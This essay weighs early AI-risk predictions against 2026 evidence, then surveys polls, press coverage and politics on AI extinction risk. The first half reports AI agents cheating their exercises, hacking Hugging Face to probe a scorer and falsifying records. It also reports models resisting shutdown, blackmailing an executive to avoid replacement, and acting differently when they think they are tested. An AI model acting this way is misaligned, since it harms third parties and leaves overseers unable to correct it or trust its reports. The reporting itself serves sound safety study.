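For years, the early advocates and their critics argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and outsiders had studied some of them closely. Six of the early claims are specific enough to compare with what these systems do. This section counts a claim as borne out if the predicted behaviour appeared without anyone arranging it, and as partly borne out if it appeared only in staged tests or in a weaker form than the advocates described. All six claims concern how AI behaves or develops, so confirming them all would not settle whether a catastrophe will follow.

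### Scoring well by the wrong means

Steve Omohundro imagined a chess robot that increased its recorded number of wins without playing chess. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while attempting something similar. The most complete outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

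OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. To pass, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers had made some of the exercises impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not let anyone in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

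Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them began looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

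Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the message board, but the motive is an interpretation. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI started took part, and those that did usually had an exercise they could not solve.

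Cheating of this kind was already common in a more ordinary form. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR's explanation was that the model could see the scoring program in the first set, which gave it more ways to exploit the score.

Real AI systems exploit the literal wording of their objectives, as early warnings predicted. In a test of hacking skill that was not designed to elicit misconduct, agents cheated without being asked to.

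### Shutdown and resources

The evidence that AI systems resist shutdown comes mostly from staged tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it interfered in seven.

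Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had treated finishing the problems as the more important instruction. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown came first, the interference stopped. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and found that some still interfered, in one case in 97% of runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result counts against the idea that models want to survive, but Omohundro's argument never depended on that idea. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like his chess robot. He also allowed that designers could counteract such drives, and in these tests a sentence or two of instruction was often enough to do so. We don't know whether that would still work when a system has much more to gain from staying on.

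Systems do acquire access and help as a means to other ends, as in the attack on Hugging Face. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge. METR did not claim to have found such a group.

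The behaviour of some of the July agents fits the simple version of the theory poorly. They took part in experiments that risked failing their own exercise, because the results would help the other agents. Nick Bostrom had allowed for something like this when he wrote that self-preservation may matter little to software that can copy itself. The agents also showed no sign of gathering resources without limit. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover, but with two steps missing: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over. Those steps would have made it the event Bostrom feared, so the agents' behaviour only partly supports the claim about shutdown and resources.

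### Good behaviour for the examiner

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that behaves well while people are testing it. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers also ran a version in which the model first considered whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

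AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour, such as withholding information from its users. The training reduced the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

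In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with earlier ape-language research. They argued that studies of scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes and often lack control conditions or a clear hypothesis. They also thought that researchers describe models as having intentions when a plainer description would do. The blackmail study is an obvious target for this criticism. A model trained on millions of stories may attempt blackmail because that is what would naturally come next in a story with an affair, a threat and an incriminating email.

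Lynch and colleagues ran controls that removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and the models stopped misbehaving. That answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't show how often such a situation would arise outside a laboratory. The July incident is a better reply, because ExploitGym had nothing to do with scheming. Agents there extensively researched how to falsify the records they expected the scorer to read, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

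Some evidence points the other way. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR used another AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was hiding its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating.

Bostrom guessed that a system would learn to hide its aims before it clumsily revealed them. So far the opposite has happened. The July agents discussed their plans in written reasoning that investigators could later read, and most of the cheating METR reported in o3 was easy to spot. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers can count only the concealment they detect. Paul Christiano also warns that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The claim is therefore partly borne out. Models do behave differently when they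 think they are being tested, but nobody has observed one that behaves well for a long time in order to gain power later.

### AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that improve the design of machines. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published measurements of how much this was happening, and their results seem to conflict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 people. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,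 which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of METR's other methods.

OpenAI measured its progress with an internal version of the same index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher.

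| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's models against Epoch's estimate | About 1.2 times |

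Part of the gap comes from the baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when it was often behind its rivals, while the OpenAI figure compares the company with an estimate for the whole frontier. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with that explanation, but METR offers two others, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

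METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is weaker than its estimate of the acceleration itself. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training computing faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right and the pace has risen by 90%, AI alone has raised it by about 70%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

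Staff at Anthropic believe the effect is far larger. In informal polls, people using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. If Anthropic's researchers are 12 times as productive but its models improve only twice as fast, most of the gain must be lost somewhere, perhaps while researchers wait for experiments to finish.

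Outsiders can't check the METR report properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and was willing to criticise it publicly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. But METR depends on the companies for access, and Mother Jones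 notes that one of the report's authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has more data that readers can examine, but the company was assessing itself. According to the report, the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for jobs that involved monitoring a training run to 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. People still came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models.

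Both reports bear out the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but neither shows an intelligence explosion. If the speed of progress doubles once and stays there, capability rises faster but does not keep accelerating. Good's argument needs each gain to bring another of at least similar size. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident. Its analysis of them is redacted.

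### Understanding what people want

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher then at Epoch AI, argued that the early advocates had been wrong to think it very hard to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. By then anyone could describe a plan to GPT-4, ask whether it was acceptable, and get an answer about as sensible as most people's. GPT-4 would have rejected the plans to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory or to end hunger by killing the hungry. Barnett said the advocates should admit that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they had expected, but he did not claim that this made AI safe.

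Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on that understanding. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis and with Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to please its sponsor, which would know that he did not want electrodes in his brain. But Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that a machine that can judge plans is useful even if it would not act on its own judgements, because developers can use them to train or check another machine. Much of the early writing does read as though nobody would have such a machine until it was too late.

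Recent evidence supports Barnett's view that AI systems understand what people want, but also the advocates' view that they may not act on that understanding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined in anyway. METR asked o3 ten times whether the kind of cheating it had just done followed its users' intentions, and it answered no every time. Christiano explains this behaviour by arguing that current training produces models that pursue high scores, which matches what people want only to the extent that the scoring is good.

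Training can also teach a model things its developers did not intend. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws, without telling it that the code was flawed. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the imaginary user in the examples requested the same flawed code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users. The result shows how little control developers have over what a system learns from its examples, although it differs from the failure described in the early writing, in which a machine takes its instructions too literally.

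The claim has proved partly correct. Describing human values to a machine has been much easier than the advocates expected, but attempts to give a machine those values still don't work reliably.

### One project ahead of the rest

In the scenario Yudkowsky defended against Robin Hanson in 2008, a single project could overtake the rest of the world, perhaps in days. The leading companies have instead stayed close together. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* used scores from a website where people choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank from 11.9% to 5.4%, and the top two ended the period 0.7% apart. The gap might look wider on a test of harder work, since many users can't tell a very good answer from an excellent one.

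Progress has also been fairly gradual. Epoch's 14 points a year and METR's doubling of pace over about 12 months are both fast by the standards of most industries, but neither is close to a jump within days. Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual, when many of his colleagues expected it to be sudden, and events so far have been closer to his prediction than to Yudkowsky's.

AI's development from 2008 to 2026 contradicts Yudkowsky's claim, although a company could have a lead that outsiders can't see, because public rankings leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and METR's main estimate depends partly on them. Yudkowsky's defenders can also say that the leap was supposed to begin only when AI could do research without people, which it can't do yet. Until it can, that part of the claim can't count as a success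 either.

### Gaps in the original case

Some of the best criticism came from people who worked on AI risk. In a 2018 talk called "How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?", Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute accepted that AI would matter enormously, but pointed out that this did not mean anyone could do much about it in advance. Someone who foresaw the Industrial Revolution, for example, might have had no good way to steer it. He also thought the arguments about accidents relied on vague concepts and toy examples, and that few people had examined these arguments closely.

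A few months later, Richard Ngo's "Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety" separated six reasons for concern. They ranged from the danger of machines that single-mindedly maximise a goal to deliberate misuse and the general disruption any powerful technology brings. People in the field had moved away from the first reason without becoming less worried. Ngo warned that keeping the same conclusion while the reasons for it change may be a sign of motivated thinking.

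The evidence of 2026 partly supports this criticism. Omohundro derived his drives from the theory of agents that maximise a utility function, and nobody has shown that today's models are agents of that kind. The July agents pursued a passing grade, but they gave up their own chances for each other and built a huge project on an untested assumption about the scorer, which does not look much like rational maximisation.

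But a prediction can come true for reasons its author did not give. The newer argument, that training rewards whatever scores well and so can produce goals nobody intended, explains the July attack more simply than Omohundro's does. It also leads to predictions of its own. One is that cheating should be most common where a model can see how its work will be scored, as METR had found with o3. Replacing the old argument with a new one is legitimate if tests could show the new one to be wrong. Ngo seems to have agreed, since he restated the case for concern in 2020 without relying on maximisation.

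Garfinkel's doubt about whether the early work made any difference is harder to answer with tests on models, and these results don't settle it. They do show one limit on early planning. A researcher in 2010 could have predicted that an AI system would cheat on its exercises, but not that the first large case would involve 1,200 copies of language models leaving each other notes.

### Forecasts with dates

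Yudkowsky's early forecasts were bad. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, and around 2001 the Singularity Institute stated on its website that its own AI would probably surpass human abilities between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties at the time and has since disowned much of what he wrote then. That is a fair excuse for him personally, but the forecasts remain part of the group's record. The mistake is also informative, because he expected a handful of people with a good theory to do what eventually took tens of thousands of specialised chips.

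Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made much better predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story starting in 2022. He predicted enormous enthusiasm for chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and systems that reason step by step in words. His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected propaganda and censorship to have divided the internet into separate political territories by 2026, but this has happened much less completely than he described. He also expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a program close to that level in 2022.

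Kokotajlo stopped at 2026 because the years after that were too hard to write. In April 2025 he and four co-authors continued the story in *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. In February 2026 he and co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been slower than predicted, at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo had already moved his expected date back to around 2030 in late 2025.

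The METR report changed the debate over how accurate the scenario's predictions are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the doubling of pace several months earlier than the scenario did. Naam says the same scenario overestimates the length of task AI can handle in real research by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because they are assessing different predictions.

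The scenario's multiplier, which reaches three in January 2027, covers only progress in algorithms, while METR measured progress of every kind. If half of all progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, then algorithms improving three times as fast, with computing growing as before, would give an overall pace of 0.5 + (0.5 × 3), or 2. METR's doubling in October 2026 would then put reality three months ahead of the scenario. This relies on METR's main estimate. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the scenario would be well ahead of reality. Naam compares the length of job an agent can finish reliably, which is closer to what a research company needs.

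### Right for ten years?

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) uses this record to argue for trusting the people who gave the warnings. He contrasts experts who make reasonable statements about AI and have been wrong for over a decade with experts whose statements seem insane. He writes of the second group, "For ten years, they've been proven right." He says the world is now five months ahead of that group's scariest predictions.

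His claim has a lot of merit when it comes to capabilities. The people who dismissed ChatGPT as fancy autocomplete, or said that models had stopped improving, were badly wrong. Between 2016 and 2024, the AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys moved their expected date for human-level AI 19 years closer. The early advocates had been much more willing to consider short timelines, and those who made detailed forecasts after 2020 did well.

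But Bregman's result is clean partly because of how he chose his groups. A group of forecasters picked in 2026 for having been right will have an excellent record. Most AI researchers neither called AI a con nor expected it to take over the world. Hanson belongs in neither group, though he was right that many companies would advance together. The people who gave the warnings also disagreed with each other. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap and Christiano did not, so they can't both have been proven right. Some made forecasts that were too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped to investigate the July attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

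The forecasts of catastrophe have no comparable record. No AI system has killed large numbers of people or taken power from a government, and few of the forecasts still taken seriously gave a date before 2026. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for the sceptics, because even if the risk had been 1% a year since 2016, there would have been about a 90% chance of ten years without one. For the same reason, the advocates can't claim those years as a success.

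Skill at forecasting capabilities helps in predicting how soon very powerful systems will arrive. It helps less in predicting what those systems will do, which depends on whether they seek power, whether they hide that they are seeking it, and whether developers can give them decent values. The claims on these points have been only partly borne out. Bregman's readers have good reason to take the advocates' dates more seriously than they did in 2016, but "proven right" accurately describes only the part of the forecast whose date has passed.

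### The timelines of November 2026

In November the advocates predicted earlier dates. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Christiano saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. In his lectures that month he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", meaning that it does so if taken at face value. According to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

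These four assessments are not independent. Much of the alarm followed the METR report, and almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic has seen its most important evidence. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Mother Jones also found that even within this community, most people expected extreme risks in a few years, not within months. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes a policy he hopes nobody will follow, so it does not contradict the much lower estimate he gave in September.

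Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed. The industry does repeat the story, but Norbert Wiener and Yudkowsky told versions of it before there was an industry to benefit. Responding to a warning from Meta's Alexandr Wang, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the danger came from the people who control the technology. Her second point may be true even if the first is wrong. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who worked for many years at Bostrom's institute, takes the opposite view. In an essay quoted in Omni's *AI-forskaren*, he argues that by the time an incident is too big to ignore, it will probably be too late to intervene.

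Naam's answer is more substantial because he uses the companies' own records. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person about four hours with 80% success. Naam calculates that agents working inside companies reach 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. He estimates that projections from test scores exceed these figures by factors of 41 and 33. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The tests use tidy tasks that a program can grade, without the unclear goals and other people's code that are common in real research.

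His choice of an 80% success rate matters a lot. The same company reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. An assistant that fails half the time is still very useful when its work is quick to check, because a researcher can run several copies and keep the best result, though it is useless for work nobody can check. Growth has not been slow at lower success rates either. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they achieved in March on tasks half as long. Some of that gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in real work has stalled.

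Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the length of task that agents can do reliably doubled every four months, real research would reach the level of the forecasts he criticises in 28 months. He thinks task length is growing much more slowly. A few more reports like OpenAI's, with the same measurements repeated each month, would show whether he is right.

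## How public and political attention rose and fell, 2014 to 2026

Public attention to these warnings has followed the evidence only loosely. The first wave of attention came in 2014 and 2015, when no AI system could do anything frightening. Concern was high again in 2023, then fell for more than a year while AI systems became much more capable. By September 2026, US senators were repeating warnings that had once circulated on specialist forums. Public worry, press coverage and political action have not always risen and fallen together.

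### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pollsters often ask about AI but rarely repeat a question word for word, which is necessary for measuring a trend. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated one from the first wave, asking Americans in April 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. The 2023 sample was only 805 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, but chance alone would not usually produce an 11-point rise.

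The Monmouth University Poll did its second round of interviews two months after ChatGPT appeared and before that year's open letters, so the letters can't explain the rise in worry about extinction. News coverage isn't an obvious explanation either, because people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing, even though their share had grown from 12% to 35%. Overall pessimism had hardly changed, with 41% saying AI would do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015 and 39% when another pollster asked in 1987. Monmouth had published its 2015 result with a comment from Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, who told worried readers that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence.

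YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The first YouGov line in the table shows how 20,810 adults answered in April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development (YouGov 2023). The late 2024 reading comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey with matching wording, and the two 2025 readings come from YouGov (2025).

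| Date | Source | Very or somewhat worried or concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 43% |

The difference between Monmouth's 55% and YouGov's 46% about two months apart isn't evidence of a fall, because Monmouth used different wording and interviewed people by telephone. YouGov's drop from 46% to 37% is real, since the margin of error for its smaller samples is about four points. The recovery in the spring of 2025 is less certain, because sampling error alone could produce a change nearly that large.

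By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals, but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If the arguments alone had persuaded people, some conservatives should have become more concerned too. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, so many people may be taking their cue from politicians they trust or dislike.

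### How wording changes the answer

In the autumn of 2026, polls could be quoted to support or dispute the claim that the public feared extinction from AI. Politico commissioned one in mid-September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. Yahoo News and YouGov had polled 1,770 adults in October 2025.

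| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Destruction is almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | 63% |
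| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but probably wouldn't call the risk high. So the table isn't evidence that concern rose between October 2025 and September 2026, and the Yahoo News result can't be used to extend YouGov's own series.

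The public's fears about AI also go beyond what the early advocates had in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In the ABC poll, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of extinction.

Answers about policy are more consistent. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Support for a complete halt varies much more. CBS News'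 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. But 48% backed a pause when Politico gave them only two options, pausing or continuing, and 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

Young people, who use AI the most, have become more pessimistic about it than older people. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over worried about extinction, compared with 46% of those under 35. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The polls' questions differed, but the change is large.

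### What newspapers printed

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016, paying online workers to mark the hopes and fears in passages about it. Coverage rose sharply from 2009, five years before *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom's and Hawking's warnings can't account for all of the first wave of attention. Throughout the period, coverage was more often optimistic than pessimistic. Fear of losing control was a minor theme, but its share of AI articles had more than tripled since the 1980s.

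The second wave was much bigger. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund collected articles from popular English-language news sites for the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Coverage of AI grew about tenfold, and journalists linked AI with danger more often than before. But counts like these overstate attention to catastrophic risk, because they include every story that mentions AI, even a report on a chatbot company's share price.

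During the third wave, in September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos pollsters that they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the figure is still high for a subject that had little place in national politics a year earlier.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Two public statements brought the concern into politics in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company did so. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This statement was much easier to sign because it didn't call for any specific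 action. According to the Associated Press, more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had not signed the March letter.

The British government held the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley that November. In May 2024, governments met again in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France called its meeting in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit", and the emphasis moved to investment and opportunity. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted the fourth meeting, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026. Its main themes were economic development and wider access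 to AI.

The Paris summit took place between the two lowest results for YouGov's question, 36% in late 2024 and 37% in March 2025. Politicians had reasons other than public opinion to stop talking about safety. A new administration had just taken office in Washington, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could come close to the best American models, so leaders were more afraid of falling behind.

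In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The request was more modest than the one in March 2023, but it came from people who would have to carry it out.

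### One resignation, 100 million views

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, writes that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike had made much the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in 48 hours.

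These counts all come from one *Fortune* article and cover different periods. *Fortune* says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and an editor verified the result. X counts repeat views by the same user, so 100 million views means far fewer than 100 million people, although Lichtenberg at one point writes as if each view were a separate account. Still, the gap of 16 to one between Coxon and Leike is too large for these problems to explain.

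Politicians responded unusually fast. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban developing superintelligence. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes. He described the accord as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves.

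### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new, and several people who had made it before him were more senior. The British magazine Prospect blames the attention he received on journalists' assumption that the people who build AI must understand it best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender complaining that reporters put critics in the "sceptics box" while treating industry insiders with awe. Such deference may well explain why insiders' warnings get a respectful hearing, but it can't explain why Coxon's spread further than Leike's, because Leike was a much better-known insider.

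The run of incidents that summer is a more promising explanation. When Sharma resigned in February, rogue AI agents were still mostly hypothetical. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got around another organisation's digital security. But the employees' letter came almost immediately after the first of these incidents and had far more eminent signatories, yet Lichtenberg does not credit it with a comparable political response.

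General opinion of AI barely moved that summer either. In March, before the incidents, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September it found that 53% did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance.

*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) shows that opinion had turned earlier. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was already 11 points higher than a year before, and 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community. Lichtenberg therefore thinks the main difference was hostility to data centres, which meant that Coxon, unlike Leike, spoke to people who already had a quarrel with the industry. He cites three tracking projects that found public opinion turning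 against data centres in February and March 2026. By the end of the summer, 77% of Americans in one survey were worried about electricity prices, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, had moved to pause or restrict them.

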